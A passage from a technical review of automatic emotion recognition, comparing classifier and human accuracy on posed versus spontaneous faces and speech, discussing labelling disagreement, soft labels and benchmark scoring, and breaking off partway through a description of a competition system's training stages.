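On FACET's prototypicality scale, the posed videos in the 2020 test averaged 50.8 and the spontaneous ones 34.3. The spread within each group was about 35 points, so many spontaneous faces were more typical than many posed ones. Prototypicality alone explained 26% of the variation in whether FACET was right. In the AFFDEX test, accuracy was 26 percentage points higher with a one-standard-deviation increase in prototypicality, 7 points higher with the same increase in complexity, and 13 points lower with the same increase in ambiguity.

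These figures probably exaggerate the effect of prototypicality itself. Happiness was both the most prototypical emotion in the AFFDEX test and by far the best recognised, so some of the 26 points may be the difference between happiness and the other emotions. The measurement is also partly circular, because the same software classified the faces and produced the action-unit scores. If it misses a lowered brow, the face appears less typical of anger and the software is more likely to misclassify it. The researchers also compare each face with the textbook pattern for its label, which may not match what the person felt. If a clip meant to frighten someone amuses her instead, her smile counts as an untypical expression of fear.

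An experiment by Yitzhak and colleagues, which Dupré and colleagues summarise, provides cleaner evidence on the effect of subtlety. CERT correctly classified 89% of intense, stereotyped expressions but only 21% of subtle ones, while human observers' accuracy fell from 88% to 79%. None of the faces were spontaneous, so subtlety was enough to greatly reduce CERT's accuracy even on performed expressions. People still recognised most of the subtle expressions, so those faces contained useful information that CERT missed.

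### Other explanations for the loss

Poor image quality cannot explain most of AFFDEX's errors. The clips mostly show faces from the front, in controlled light against plain backgrounds, at a resolution of at least 720 × 576 pixels. AFFDEX also recognized nearly all the happy faces in the same databases, which would be surprising if the images were too poor to analyse. Conditions were less equal in the FACET test, where the spontaneous videos had smaller faces and more head movement, so some of that 26-point gap may come from recording conditions rather than behaviour.

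AFFDEX had low accuracy in its test, but the test included no posed clips, so it can't measure how much accuracy drops from posed to spontaneous faces. Dupré and colleagues cite a score of 73% for AFFDEX on standardised photographs of posed expressions, but those were still images of other people, and the score probably came from another version of the software. The FACET test includes both posed and spontaneous videos, but they show different people, who may differ in age, culture or expressiveness. The Extended DISFA recordings would make a fairer test because they contain both posed and spontaneous expressions from the same people.

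The labels on these clips are a further problem, since most give the emotion that the researchers meant to evoke, which the person may not have felt or shown. The AFFDEX test's scoring is also a problem. To get one answer per video, the researchers averaged each emotion's score over all the frames, and the clips lasted from 5 seconds to more than 2 minutes. Two seconds of fear make up about 3% of the average for a one-minute clip, so a smile that lasts for half the clip will easily outweigh them.

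AFFDEX 1.0 is also an old version. *AFFDEX 2 A Real Time Facial Expression Analysis Toolkit* (2025), a paper by the toolkit's makers, reports that AFFDEX 2 detects action units about 4% better. The new version still computes emotions by combining action-unit predictions, so better detection alone may not stop it from labelling frightened smiles as happiness. Models that learn emotions directly from video could avoid that step. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025), a survey, finds that general-purpose models that accept video do worse than specialised emotion models unless they are tuned for the task. Its tests include the usual benchmarks DFEW and IEMOCAP, where the people on screen are acting, so a high score on them would not show that a model labels spontaneous frightened smiles correctly.

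### People also do worse on spontaneous faces

If human observers have the same trouble, some of the loss must come from the faces and not from faults in the software. Krumhuber et al. showed 162 of their videos to 124 people, who were right about 65% of the time, almost the same as FACET. Both people and FACET did better on the posed videos. Observers recognised expressions more easily when they looked more intense and less easily when they looked more natural. A related study, *Emotion recognition from posed and spontaneous dynamic expressions*, found that FACET-style analysis was more accurate than people on prototypical posed faces and as accurate as people on spontaneous ones.

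In the 2020 comparison of eight classifiers, people were 72% accurate and the classifiers averaged 54%. The labels may explain part of this gap, because the makers of UT Dallas labelled its clips by looking at the faces, so human observers only had to agree with other human observers. In *The emotion–facial expression link*, Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) set the harder task of inferring from people's spontaneous expressions what they said they had felt. Human observers and the automatic classifier both had low accuracy on this task.

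Cong, Yurdum and colleagues (2025), in *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions*, removed the biggest weakness of the software tests by recording the same people twice. They asked 40 Dutch and 39 Chinese adults to describe events in their lives when they had felt each of four negative emotions (anger, disgust, fear and sadness) and four positive ones (joy, pride, compassion and love). Afterwards these adults posed each emotion without speaking. They then chose the few seconds of each recording that best showed the emotion. Observers watched these clips without sound and picked one of the eight labels, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

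Dutch observers recognised the emotion in 32.5% of the posed Dutch clips and 18.7% of the spontaneous ones. Chinese observers recognised it in 40.2% of the posed Chinese clips and 18.7% of the spontaneous ones. In a third study, 1,500 observers from both countries judged clips from both, and the gap for faces from their own culture was smaller, at 33.6% for posed clips and 24.3% for spontaneous ones. The gap probably narrowed partly because Cong and colleagues had dropped the clips that earlier observers could not recognise above chance, which removed about half of the Chinese spontaneous clips but only 13% of the Chinese posed ones.

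Negative emotions as a group were easier to recognize than positive ones when people posed them, but harder when the expressions were spontaneous. The table gives simple averages of the recognition rates for the first two studies, with joy on its own line.

| | Dutch, posed | Dutch, spontaneous | Chinese, posed | Chinese, spontaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four negative emotions | 34.8% | 16.2% | 42.6% | 10.7% |
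| Joy | 57.4% | 32.3% | 66.8% | 55.9% |
| Pride, compassion and love | 21.6% | 17.4% | 28.1% | 16.8% |

Joy was the easiest emotion throughout, and it accounts for much of the reversal. Without it, the Dutch observers' advantage for spontaneous positive emotions shrinks to about one point, though the Chinese observers' advantage is still six. Chinese observers recognised spontaneous anger, disgust and fear less often than chance, so they must have read something else in those faces. AFFDEX's results look similar, with accuracy staying high for happiness but falling sharply for the negative emotions. A developer who tests only on posed faces can therefore misjudge which emotions a classifier handles well, as well as its overall accuracy.

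Cong and colleagues suggest that people may hold back negative feelings when they tell a story. Their participants did report feeling the positive emotions more strongly than the negative ones during the retelling. Some people were talking in the spontaneous clips, which moves the mouth and can hide an expression, and the researchers did not match the posed and spontaneous faces for strength of movement. These differences limit the comparison. The observers also had no sound, so they could not use the speaker's words or tone of voice.

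## Measuring the loss of accuracy on spontaneous speech

In *Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2009), Schuller, Vlasenko and colleagues compared nine speech corpora. Their classifier achieved a macro recall of 84.6% on Emo-DB, a set of German recordings made by actors. The same method achieved only 23.5% on SmartKom, a set of recordings of people talking to a computer system. Both corpora have seven emotion classes, so guessing would give about 14%.

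The use of actors is unlikely to explain the whole 61-point difference. SmartKom's recordings contain street noise and long pauses. Its annotators watched the speakers' faces as well as listening to them, so some labels may describe emotions that can't be heard in the voice. SmartKom's speakers also chose their own words, while Emo-DB's actors all spoke the same ten sentences.

### Pitch, loudness, voice quality and mixed emotion

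Speech researchers commonly assume that actors exaggerate. In this view, an actor playing anger uses a wider range of pitch, speaks much louder and sounds harsher, while an angry person in ordinary conversation may show only traces of these changes. Harshness is one aspect of voice quality, along with breathiness and creakiness. Software estimates voice quality partly from small irregularities in the vibration of the vocal folds.

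Busso and colleagues say they collected podcasts instead of hiring actors partly because actors exaggerate. Yeung, He and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations*, suggest that classifiers trained on exaggerated speech mistake subdued patients for neutral ones. Neither team compared the pitch range, loudness or voice quality of posed and spontaneous speech, so both are assuming that posed speech is exaggerated. A fair test would record the same speakers posing and talking freely into the same microphone, much as Cong and colleagues filmed the same faces twice. Comparing Emo-DB with podcasts would not be enough, because moving a microphone can change the recorded loudness.

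Annotators' labels give better evidence that spontaneous emotion is often weak or mixed. *The INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge* (Schuller, Steidl and Batliner, 2009) describes FAU Aibo, a collection of German children's speech in which five annotators labelled each of 48,401 words. A majority chose "neutral" for 81% of the words and "angry" for only 84 words. For 10% of the words, no label had a majority. In MSP-Podcast, no single emotion received the most votes for 18% of the turns, even though the team had searched for emotional speech. Some of this disagreement may come from careless annotators or unclear recordings, so it is not an exact measure of mixed feelings.

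### Fixed and free wording

Pitch, loudness and timing depend on the words as well as on the emotion. When an actor says the same sentence angrily and then sadly, most of the difference between the two recordings comes from the emotion. When people choose their own words, a rise in pitch may only mean that someone asked a question.

Schuller and colleagues' comparison of nine corpora gives a rough measure of how much accuracy classifiers lose on spontaneous speech. They ran two kinds of classifier on each corpus. The first used a support vector machine to classify each utterance from 6,552 statistics, such as the mean and range of the pitch. The second modelled the sound frame by frame. They tested both on speakers who were not in the training data.

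| Corpus | Speech | Wording | Classes | Macro recall, utterance statistics | Macro recall, frame by frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emo-DB | Posed | Fixed | 7 | 84.6% | 73.2% |
| eNTERFACE | Posed after hearing a story | Fixed | 6 | 72.5% | 67.1% |
| SUSAS | Real stress, such as roller coaster rides | Fixed | 4 | 61.4% | 55.0% |
| DES | Posed | Fixed | 5 | 59.9% | 45.3% |
| ABC | Role play of a flight | Scripted | 6 | 55.5% | 48.8% |
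| AVIC | Spontaneous, product presentation | Free | 3 | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| VAM | Spontaneous, television talk show | Free | 4 | 37.6% | 38.4% |
| SAL | Spontaneous, talking to a computer | Free | 4 | 29.9% | 34.0% |
| SmartKom | Spontaneous, talking to a computer | Free | 7 | 23.5% | 28.6% |

Utterance statistics did better on all five corpora with fixed or scripted wording, by about 9 points on average, and worse on all four with free wording, by about 5 points. Schuller and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the varying length of unscripted turns, which makes one set of statistics per turn less suitable. A developer who compared the two methods only on Emo-DB would therefore choose the wrong one for conversation.

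Results on SUSAS suggest that spontaneous emotion is not always hard to recognise. The speakers in SUSAS were under real stress and the recordings are noisy, but the classifier did about as well on it as on DES, which has actors recorded in normal conditions. The SUSAS speakers said single words from a list of 35, and one of the four classes was screaming. Strong emotion and a small vocabulary may have made up for the noise.

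The choice of which recordings to keep also affects accuracy. Emo-DB and DES both contain short sentences spoken by actors, but classifier scores on them differ by 25 points. The usual version of Emo-DB leaves out recordings that listeners often misjudged, while the makers of DES kept theirs. Listeners recognised the emotion in 84% of the selected Emo-DB recordings and 67% of the DES ones.

### Children and a robot dog

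The first open competition in speech emotion recognition, held at the Interspeech conference in 2009, used the FAU Aibo recordings. In these, 51 children aged 10 to 13 gave orders to Sony's robot dog Aibo and believed that it was responding to them. A hidden operator made the robot follow a fixed sequence of actions, which sometimes did not match the children's orders and so provoked emotional reactions. The children wore good wireless headsets, so poor sound is not the main difficulty.

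The organisers divided the speech into 18,216 short phrases and used them all, including the unclear ones. Competitors trained their classifiers on speech from children at one school and tested them on speech from children at another. One task was to separate negative phrases from the rest, and the other was to sort phrases into five classes: angry, emphatic, neutral, positive and everything else.

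The organisers' best simple classifiers had a macro recall of 67.7% on two classes and 38.2% on five, against 50% and 20% for guessing. The organisers reached the five-class score by standardising the acoustic features and balancing the classes in the training data. Without those two steps, the support vector machine classified 65.6% of all phrases correctly, compared with 65.1% for always answering "neutral", and its macro recall was only 28.9%.

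Schuller and colleagues also report earlier experiments on selected parts of the same recordings. With four classes and only speech on which a majority of annotators agreed, macro recall was above 65%. With only very prototypical examples it was close to 80%, and with two classes it exceeded 90%. These experiments differ from the competition in other ways besides the selection, but all their examples were spontaneous. Dropping unclear cases can therefore make spontaneous speech look almost as easy to classify as Emo-DB.

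The best competitors in the 2009 challenge reached 70.3% on two classes and 41.7% on five, and combining the top entries raised this to 71.2% and 44.0%. Fifteen years later, Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and colleagues (2024), in *INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge Revisited*, tried 43 newer models on the same split and tuned the five most promising. Their best results were 71.7% and 45.4%. Even this small gain overstates the improvement, because they deliberately chose the best settings using the test set, with more attempts than the 25 that each original team had.

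Newer models did not do consistently better than older ones. The correlation between a model's year of publication and its score was about 0.1 on both tasks, although some large models failed to learn anything with the standard settings and might have done better with different ones. Because the study used only audio and tested the models only on this one set of children's speech, it is good evidence that this dataset is still hard, but weaker evidence that the field as a whole has not improved.

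### Training on one corpus and testing on another

All these scores come from classifiers trained and tested on the same corpus. A classifier in a product would have to handle new microphones, rooms and speakers at once. In *Cross-Corpus Acoustic Emotion Recognition*, first published in 2010, Schuller, Vlasenko and colleagues tested how well classifiers handle such a change. They tested on Emo-DB, DES, eNTERFACE and SmartKom, and added AVIC and SUSAS only as training data.

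Because the corpora have different labels, each experiment used only emotions that the training and test sets shared. The researchers tried every group of two to six shared emotions across 23 combinations of training and test data, which made 409 experiments. They also tested high against low arousal and positive against negative valence, which brought the total to 455. They ran each experiment with four ways of standardising the acoustic features, which gave 1,820 results.

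Accuracy fell sharply compared with training and testing on the same corpus. On the three corpora with posed or story-prompted speech, average macro recall stayed well above chance, and the easiest pairs of emotions had an error rate of about 20%. On SmartKom, macro recall was only slightly above chance.

SmartKom is a poor test of whether classifiers trained on posed speech fail on spontaneous speech. In the nine-corpus comparison, a similar classifier trained on SmartKom itself reached only 23.5%, so training on another corpus could lower accuracy only a little further. *A Cross-Corpus Study on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2022) lists other differences between corpora, such as language, speakers' age and labelling scheme, any of which can lower a cross-corpus score.

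### The best scores in 2025

Naini and colleagues report that 93 teams took part in the more recent Interspeech 2025 competition, which used podcast speech and had different speakers in the training and test data. The categorical test had 3,200 clips, 400 for each of eight emotions, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

The winner, described in *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025), was an ensemble of 14 models, most of which used a transcript as well as the voice. It had a macro-F1 of 0.432 and classified 43.2% of the clips correctly. Its macro-F1 was 0.472 on a test set the team made from the released data, but the team had also used that set to choose its models, which tends to inflate a score.

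Other leading systems were close behind. *ABHINAYA* (2025) presents the fourth-placed system, which scored a macro-F1 of 0.418 in the competition. An updated version scored 0.440 when the organisers tested it after the deadline. The organisers' baseline, which used only the voice, scored 0.329.

Scores on posed speech are often much higher. Yeung and colleagues cite weighted F1 scores from 49% to 84% for emotion2vec+, a recent speech model, on benchmarks such as RAVDESS, a collection recorded by 24 actors. The tests differ in other ways too, so the difference between 43% and 84% does not measure the effect of spontaneous behaviour alone.

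- **Number of classes.** In the 2009 comparison, the classifier using utterance statistics had a macro recall of 87.0% on DES when it only had to separate high from low arousal, and 59.9% when it had to name one of five emotions. The recordings and speakers were the same.
- **Speaker overlap.** When a random split puts the same actor in both the training and the test data, a model can learn how that actor performs anger. The organisers of the 2009 competition complained that most studies still allowed this. The 84.6% on Emo-DB did not benefit from it, because that classifier never trained on the actor it was tested on.
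- **Fixed sentences.** An Emo-DB classifier has already heard every test sentence in training. A podcast classifier meets new sentences all the time, although these can also help it. "I'm furious" gives away the emotion in a way that a neutral sentence about a cloth on a fridge cannot.
- **The score itself.** Weighted F1, unlike macro-F1, gives common emotions more influence than rare ones.

To measure the loss fairly, researchers would train a current model on posed speech and test it on both posed and spontaneous speech from new speakers, keeping the emotions and microphones the same. The 2025 competition did not allow this comparison because all its training and test clips came from podcasts.

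### Three test sets from one corpus

MSP-Podcast has three test sets that went through the same noise filters, so comparing them comes close to a natural experiment on how the choice of clips affects accuracy. Test 1 resembles the full corpus, and Test 2 is the one the team collected without emotion models. Test 3 has equal numbers of the eight emotions, and the 2025 competition used an early version of it.

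Busso and colleagues trained a WavLM classifier and tested it on all three. Accuracy in this table is their micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every clip has one label and gets one prediction. The neutral shares count only clips labelled with one of the eight emotions. Alpha measures agreement and, like kappa, corrects for chance, but it also works for ratings on a scale.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
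|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral clips | 34% | 58% | 12.5% |
| Annotator agreement on emotions (kappa) | 0.412 | 0.294 | 0.510 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.297 | 0.206 | 0.356 |
| Accuracy | 39.4% | 28.0% | 37.3% |
| Annotator agreement on arousal (alpha) | 0.471 | 0.205 | 0.610 |
| CCC for arousal | 0.724 | 0.547 | 0.632 |

Macro-F1 and kappa rank the three sets in the same order. Part of this pattern comes from the mix of emotions in each set, but speech collected without searching for emotion may well also be harder for both people and classifiers.

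Suppose a classifier detects 40% of fearful clips and mislabels 2% of all other clips as fearful. On Test 3, it finds 160 of the 400 fearful clips and raises 56 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.52. Test 2 has only 116 fearful clips among more than 11,000, so the classifier finds about 46 of them and raises about 231 false alarms. Its F1 for fear drops to 0.24, although its detection and false-alarm rates are unchanged.

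The mix of emotions affects kappa as well. If every annotator picked the labelled emotion 75% of the time and otherwise chose one of the other seven at random, kappa would be about 0.51 on Test 3, which matches the real figure. It would be about 0.42 on a set with Test 2's mix. The real figure for Test 2 is 0.294, so under these assumptions the mix explains less than half of the difference in kappa between the two sets. Some of the rest arises because Test 3 was built without clips on which the annotators failed to settle on an emotion, which make up 19% of Test 2.

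Annotator agreement alone does not determine the score either. Annotators agreed more about arousal on Test 3 than on Test 1, but WavLM predicted arousal better on Test 1.

The accuracy on Test 2 is more worrying for anyone planning to use such a classifier. A program that always answered "neutral" would label 58% of these clips correctly, twice as many as WavLM, although its macro-F1 would be only 0.09. Even if every clip WavLM labelled correctly were neutral, it would have recognised fewer than half of the neutral clips. In ordinary conversation it would therefore often report emotions that the annotators did not hear. Testing WavLM on a sample from Test 1 with the same mix of emotions as Test 2 would show how much of the loss remains when the mix is the same.

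### A pilot in a spine clinic

Yeung and colleagues tested ready-made classifiers on speech from a spine clinic in Shenzhen, the kind of place where developers hope to use them. Between January and April 2026, they recorded consultations in Mandarin using a microphone worn by the clinician. They took one utterance from each of 65 people, 31 patients and 34 relatives. Up to six trained annotators labelled each utterance as happy, sad, fearful, angry, surprised or neutral, and a clinician chose the label where they disagreed most.

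The team ran three open-source systems, emotion2vec+, SenseVoice and FunASR, without training them on clinic speech. SenseVoice and FunASR gave identical answers for all 65 utterances. FunASR is a toolkit that can run other models, so the two may have been the same classifier.

| Label | Utterances | Recognised by SenseVoice and FunASR | Recognised by emotion2vec+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 38 | 37 | 32 |
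| Sad | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Happy | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Fearful | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Surprised | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Angry | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 65 | 40 (61.5%) | 36 (55.4%) |

Always answering "neutral" would have been right 38 times, or 58.5% of the time. SenseVoice did slightly better and emotion2vec+ slightly worse. Macro recall was about 24% to 25% for all three systems, compared with 17% for guessing.

Yeung and colleagues also calculated a "macro-average per-class accuracy" of 85% to 87%, but always answering "neutral" would score 86%. This measure gives credit for every emotion that a classifier correctly leaves out. For example, a system that never detects anger still gets credit for the 62 of 65 utterances that are not angry. A buyer would therefore learn almost nothing from this score alone.

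The errors matter most for the patients, because SenseVoice recognised none of their emotional utterances. The only three it recognised were happy utterances from relatives. It missed all nine sad utterances, seven of which came from patients.

There are too few recordings to estimate accuracy precisely. The 95% confidence interval for SenseVoice's accuracy runs from 49% to 73%, and three angry utterances are not enough to judge how well any system detects anger. The labels are also unreliable, with a median kappa of 0.23 and almost no agreement on fear and surprise, so some of the emotions the systems missed may not have been present.

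The pilot cannot separate the effects of behaviour from those of recording conditions either. The microphone was on the clinician rather than on the person whose emotion was being classified, and noise reduction may have removed faint cues in the voice. Utterances lasted up to 50 seconds, so a brief moment of fear could be lost among neutral sentences. The hospital also planned to publish edited, anonymised videos of the consultations on social media, which may have made people more guarded than they would be in private. Asking some of the same people to act out the six emotions in the same room, with the same microphone, would help show how much of the failure comes from the recording.

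## Labelling spontaneous emotion and training on labels that disagree

In acted recordings, the label is the emotion the actor was told to play. Spontaneous behaviour follows no such instruction, so whoever labels a recording of it has to decide whose judgement of the emotion to use.

### Four labels for one clip

Suppose a researcher films a drama student while she watches a video of a decaying animal. He picked the video because it disgusts most viewers, but he has asked her to look frightened. She finds the exercise funny and tells him so afterwards. Five annotators see only her raised brows and open mouth. Three label her expression as surprise and two label it as fear.

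| Whose view the label records | Label | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction to the actor | Fear | The classifier recovered the instruction |
| The researcher's choice of video | Disgust | The classifier recovered the intended effect |
| The student's own report | Happiness | The classifier matched what she said she felt |
| Most of the annotators | Surprise | The classifier matched what observers saw |

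A classifier that answers "surprise" may be correct according to the annotators' label but wrong according to a label from the researcher or the person filmed. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) points out that such scores always measure agreement with somebody's judgement, although researchers often call it accuracy. The researcher's label rests on an assumption, such as that a carcass evokes disgust and not curiosity, and the person filmed may be unaware of a feeling or have no word for it. Sensors do not settle the matter either, since an angry person's skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same.

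The labels in CK+ and Emo-DB started as the emotions people were asked to show, and researchers then dropped recordings that did not look or sound right. In the AFFDEX test, the labels were mostly the emotions that researchers meant to evoke. AffectNet and MSP-Podcast, like most other large datasets of spontaneous behaviour, record the emotions that annotators perceived.

Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers often confuse how well observers read a person's feelings with how observers respond to the look of a face. A classifier trained on annotators' votes learns to predict how observers respond. That may be enough for a call centre that wants to know which customers sound angry to a listener, but a clinic trying to identify patients who are afraid needs the patients' own reports, at least to test the classifier.

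### Do faces reveal what people feel?

Psychologists disagree about how closely facial expressions match feelings. If the match were close, the choice of label would hardly matter. Barrett and colleagues argue that textbook expressions are too unreliable for inferring a person's emotion. In one meta-analysis of 76 studies that they cite, people showed the expected expression in about 22% of emotional episodes, and the averages for individual emotions ranged from 11% to 35%.

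In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found that emotions occurred with their complete textbook expressions an average of 13% of the time, or 23% when partial expressions also counted. The correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and the intensity of its expected expression was 0.30.

Field studies give similar results. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other smiled with raised cheeks, the textbook sign of happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted this smile better than how happy the fighter felt. Posed faces may be closer to the textbook because people pose what they believe an emotion looks like.

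These percentages resemble recall. The equivalent of precision is largely unknown, because most studies do not report how often an expression appears without the emotion. If angry people scowled 22% of the time, everyone else scowled 3% of the time, and 5% of people were angry, only about 28% of the people scowling at any moment would be angry.

*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a comment on Durán and Fernández-Dols's meta-analysis, interprets the same results very differently, calling the association substantial and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology. Both readings seem defensible, because a correlation of 0.30 is decent evidence that feelings and faces are linked but accounts for only 9% of the variation, far too little to label one person's clip.

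The psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner think that six emotions, each with one typical face, cover only a fraction of what faces express. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used neural networks to analyse facial expressions and their contexts, such as weddings and sporting competitions. Their data were six million public videos from 144 countries, according to Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021). Each expression was associated with a distinct set of contexts, and these associations were 70% preserved across 12 world regions. Expressions therefore vary systematically with context, but the context of a video does not establish what each person in it felt.

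*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) did ask people what they felt. The study collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching short videos, and the viewers chose from 34 emotions to describe their reactions. One American viewer's face predicted Americans' average reported feelings about a video with a correlation of 0.26. With faces averaged over many viewers, the correlation rose to 0.70. For Japanese viewers, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.80.

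The researchers compared each prediction with reports from other viewers, so the 0.26 does not measure how well a face reveals that person's own feelings. The recordings are also not fully spontaneous, because they told participants to react expressively, after some people in a pilot said they had held back.

If Barrett and colleagues are right, textbook expressions will be uncommon in spontaneous data and the same smile will accompany several emotions. Adding information about the situation would then help more than adding training faces. Cowen and Keltner's view implies that models with more categories and finer measurement of movement should keep improving, especially when they average over many people.

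Neither view gives much reason to expect high accuracy for one clip of one person, which is what most products need. Both are compatible with the low accuracy that Tcherkassof and Dupré found against self-reports. A developer has better evidence for estimating how an audience feels about a film than for judging a single job applicant.

Some emotions may not have a recognisable facial expression. *More than just smiling*, a study of 22 positive emotions, found 13 facial patterns that each marked one or two emotions. Five emotions, including admiration, had no specific pattern.

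### Why annotators disagree

Observers' judgments of emotion agree substantially when averaged over many people. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* reports that expressions of 12 emotion concepts, including anger, fear and joy, had shared meanings in all six countries studied. Individual annotators agree much less, with an overall kappa of only 0.41 in MSP-Podcast.

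Some of the disagreement between labels is error. Around September 2021, Busso and colleagues noticed crowdsourcing accounts, apparently bots, labelling whole batches of podcast clips "happy". They eventually removed 430 workers and 44,968 annotations, and switched to student annotators.

Other disagreement contains information about the clip. Besides choosing a main emotion, annotators could mark every emotion they heard from a longer list of 16, and they most often added concern, amusement and frustration. A speaker who sounds both worried and annoyed doesn't fit neatly into any of the eight main categories, so one annotator may choose fear and another anger.

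Quality control can make it hard to tell error from honest disagreement. The students received weekly reports on how well they agreed with one another. Those who fell below a threshold had to relabel clips and then look at the other students' answers. This catches careless work, but it may also teach careful students to give the answer they expect from the others.

The usual rule keeps only the emotion with the most votes, so a clip with five votes for anger gets the same label as one with three for anger and two for sadness. A clip whose votes split two-two-one gets no label, and many developers discard it. According to Feng and colleagues, 15,932 training clips in the 2025 competition, about 19% of the training data, had no winning emotion.

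Disagreement also limits the score any classifier can reach. *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* calls this limit the noise ceiling and estimates it from how inconsistently people label the same face. Suppose 60% of all potential annotators would call a clip angry and 40% would call it sad. The majority of a random panel of five would choose "sad" 32% of the time. The best possible classifier would always answer "angry" for such clips and would match the panel's label only 68% of the time. With 15 annotators, the majority would choose "sad" 21% of the time, so larger panels raise the ceiling.

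Labelling habits may also differ between datasets. Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026), in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, trained face classifiers on three collections of web images. One classifier trained on RAF-DB had 92% accuracy on RAF-DB and 49% on AffectNet. When they trained it on AffectNet instead, it had 67% accuracy on AffectNet and 75% on RAF-DB. They attribute some of the differences to independent labelling, but the images differ too, and RAF-DB seems to be the easier test.

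### Labels with and without the conversation

Annotators may also change their minds when they learn more about the situation. *Context Reconsidered* gives the example of a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams just after she beat her sister at the 2008 US Open. Viewers interpret the emotion in her face differently when they see the full photograph.

*MSP-Conversation* (Martinez-Lucas, Mote and colleagues, 2026) compares emotion ratings of speech heard with and without the surrounding conversation. It uses 12,555 turns for which MSP-Podcast already had ratings from people who heard each turn alone. New annotators listened to three to seven minutes of conversation at a time and moved a joystick as the emotion changed. The researchers shifted these ratings by three seconds to allow for reaction time, then averaged them over each turn.

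The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.46 for valence, 0.53 for arousal and 0.44 for dominance. Even for arousal, they share only 28% of their variance. Context is probably one reason, but the comparison can't show how much it matters, because a joystick and a seven-point scale may produce different ratings. Random error in either set also lowers the correlation.

The result still matters for interpreting test scores. On MSP-Podcast's main test set, WavLM's valence predictions have a CCC of 0.72 with the ratings of isolated turns. A classifier can apparently match those ratings more closely than they match ratings of turns heard in conversation, although the two figures come from different selections of clips. A developer whose product will follow whole conversations should have annotators listen to whole conversations too.

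### Training on all the votes

A soft label keeps the share of votes for each emotion. Three votes for anger and two for sadness become 0.6 and 0.4. The classifier then learns by minimising the cross-entropy,

loss = −Σ q log p,

where q is an emotion's share of the votes and p is the classifier's probability for it. Suppose one classifier gives this clip 0.95 for anger and 0.05 for sadness, while another gives 0.6 and 0.4. If the label is simply "anger", their losses are 0.05 and 0.51, so training favours the overconfident answer. With the soft label the losses are 1.23 and 0.67, and training favours the answer that matches the votes.

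Feng and colleagues used a related loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q log(q/p). It equals the cross-entropy minus a quantity that depends only on the votes, so both losses give the network the same gradients. Feng and colleagues mention earlier work in which soft cross-entropy consistently did better. Any such advantage presumably comes from another difference in the set-up, such as how the software averages the losses.

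Five votes per clip is a small sample, so Feng and colleagues removed a random 20% of the annotations during training, all from the four common categories (neutral, happy, sad and angry). For example, removing one neutral vote from a clip with three neutral and two fear votes changes its label from 60:40 to 50:50. They also joined clips of common emotions to clips of rare ones and averaged their labels. Together, these steps raised macro-F1 only from 0.401 to 0.406. Feng and colleagues used a single random seed, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

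They also multiplied each emotion's share of the votes by the inverse of its overall frequency, which can change a label drastically. If neutral votes are 20 times as common as fear votes, the label for a clip with 60% neutral and 40% fear votes becomes 7% neutral and 93% fear. This weighting suits a competition with equal numbers of each emotion, but in everyday speech it would cause many false reports of fear.

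### Doubtful labels on face images

Soft labels need several votes per image. When an image has only one label, a network can instead learn to estimate how reliable that label is. One method adds a small branch to the network that gives each image a reliability value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies its raw emotion scores by this value before converting them to probabilities.

Suppose the only choices are happiness and fear, and a smiling face labelled "fear" has raw scores of 4 for happiness and 0 for fear.

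| Label | Loss with trust 1 | Loss with trust 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 4.02 | 0.91 |
| Happiness | 0.02 | 0.51 |

Training lowers the loss, so it lowers the trust value for the image labelled "fear" and would raise it if the same image were labelled "happiness". At a trust value of 0.1, the doubtful image also has about a sixteenth of its former influence on the raw scores.

After some training, the software can also replace labels. A typical rule changes a label when another emotion's probability exceeds the labelled emotion's by more than a fixed margin, such as 0.2. An image labelled "fear" with probabilities of 0.62 for surprise and 0.21 for fear would become "surprise". An image labelled "anger" with 0.45 for disgust and 0.35 for anger would keep its label because the difference is only 0.10.

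This method can correct careless labels, but it is risky for spontaneous faces. A network that treats every smile as happiness will rate a correct "fear" label on a tense smile as unlikely and may replace it, adding its own mistake to the training data. Someone should check a sample of the changed labels for each emotion, especially the rare ones. Jamróz and colleagues suggest dropping doubtful images altogether, but this is also risky because the remaining faces may be clearer than those the classifier will be used on.

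### MEDUSA's four training stages

MEDUSA, the system that won the 2025 speech competition, combines soft labels with several ways of giving rare emotions more influence. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues trained it in four stages.

1. They trained each of 14 models on the whole training set. The loss combined cross-entropy on soft labels with the squared error for valence, arousal and dominance. It also gave extra weight to rare emotions, in proportion to the square root of the inverse of their frequency. With 29,243 neutral and 1,120 fearful clips in the competition's training data, a fearful clip counts about 5 times as much as a neutral one. Without the square root it would count 26 times as much.
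2. They continued training on balanced samples, with equal numbers of clips for each emotion, and drew a new sample for every pass. A sample that includes each fearful clip once has room for only about 4% of the neutral clips, so redrawing lets the model hear more of them over time.
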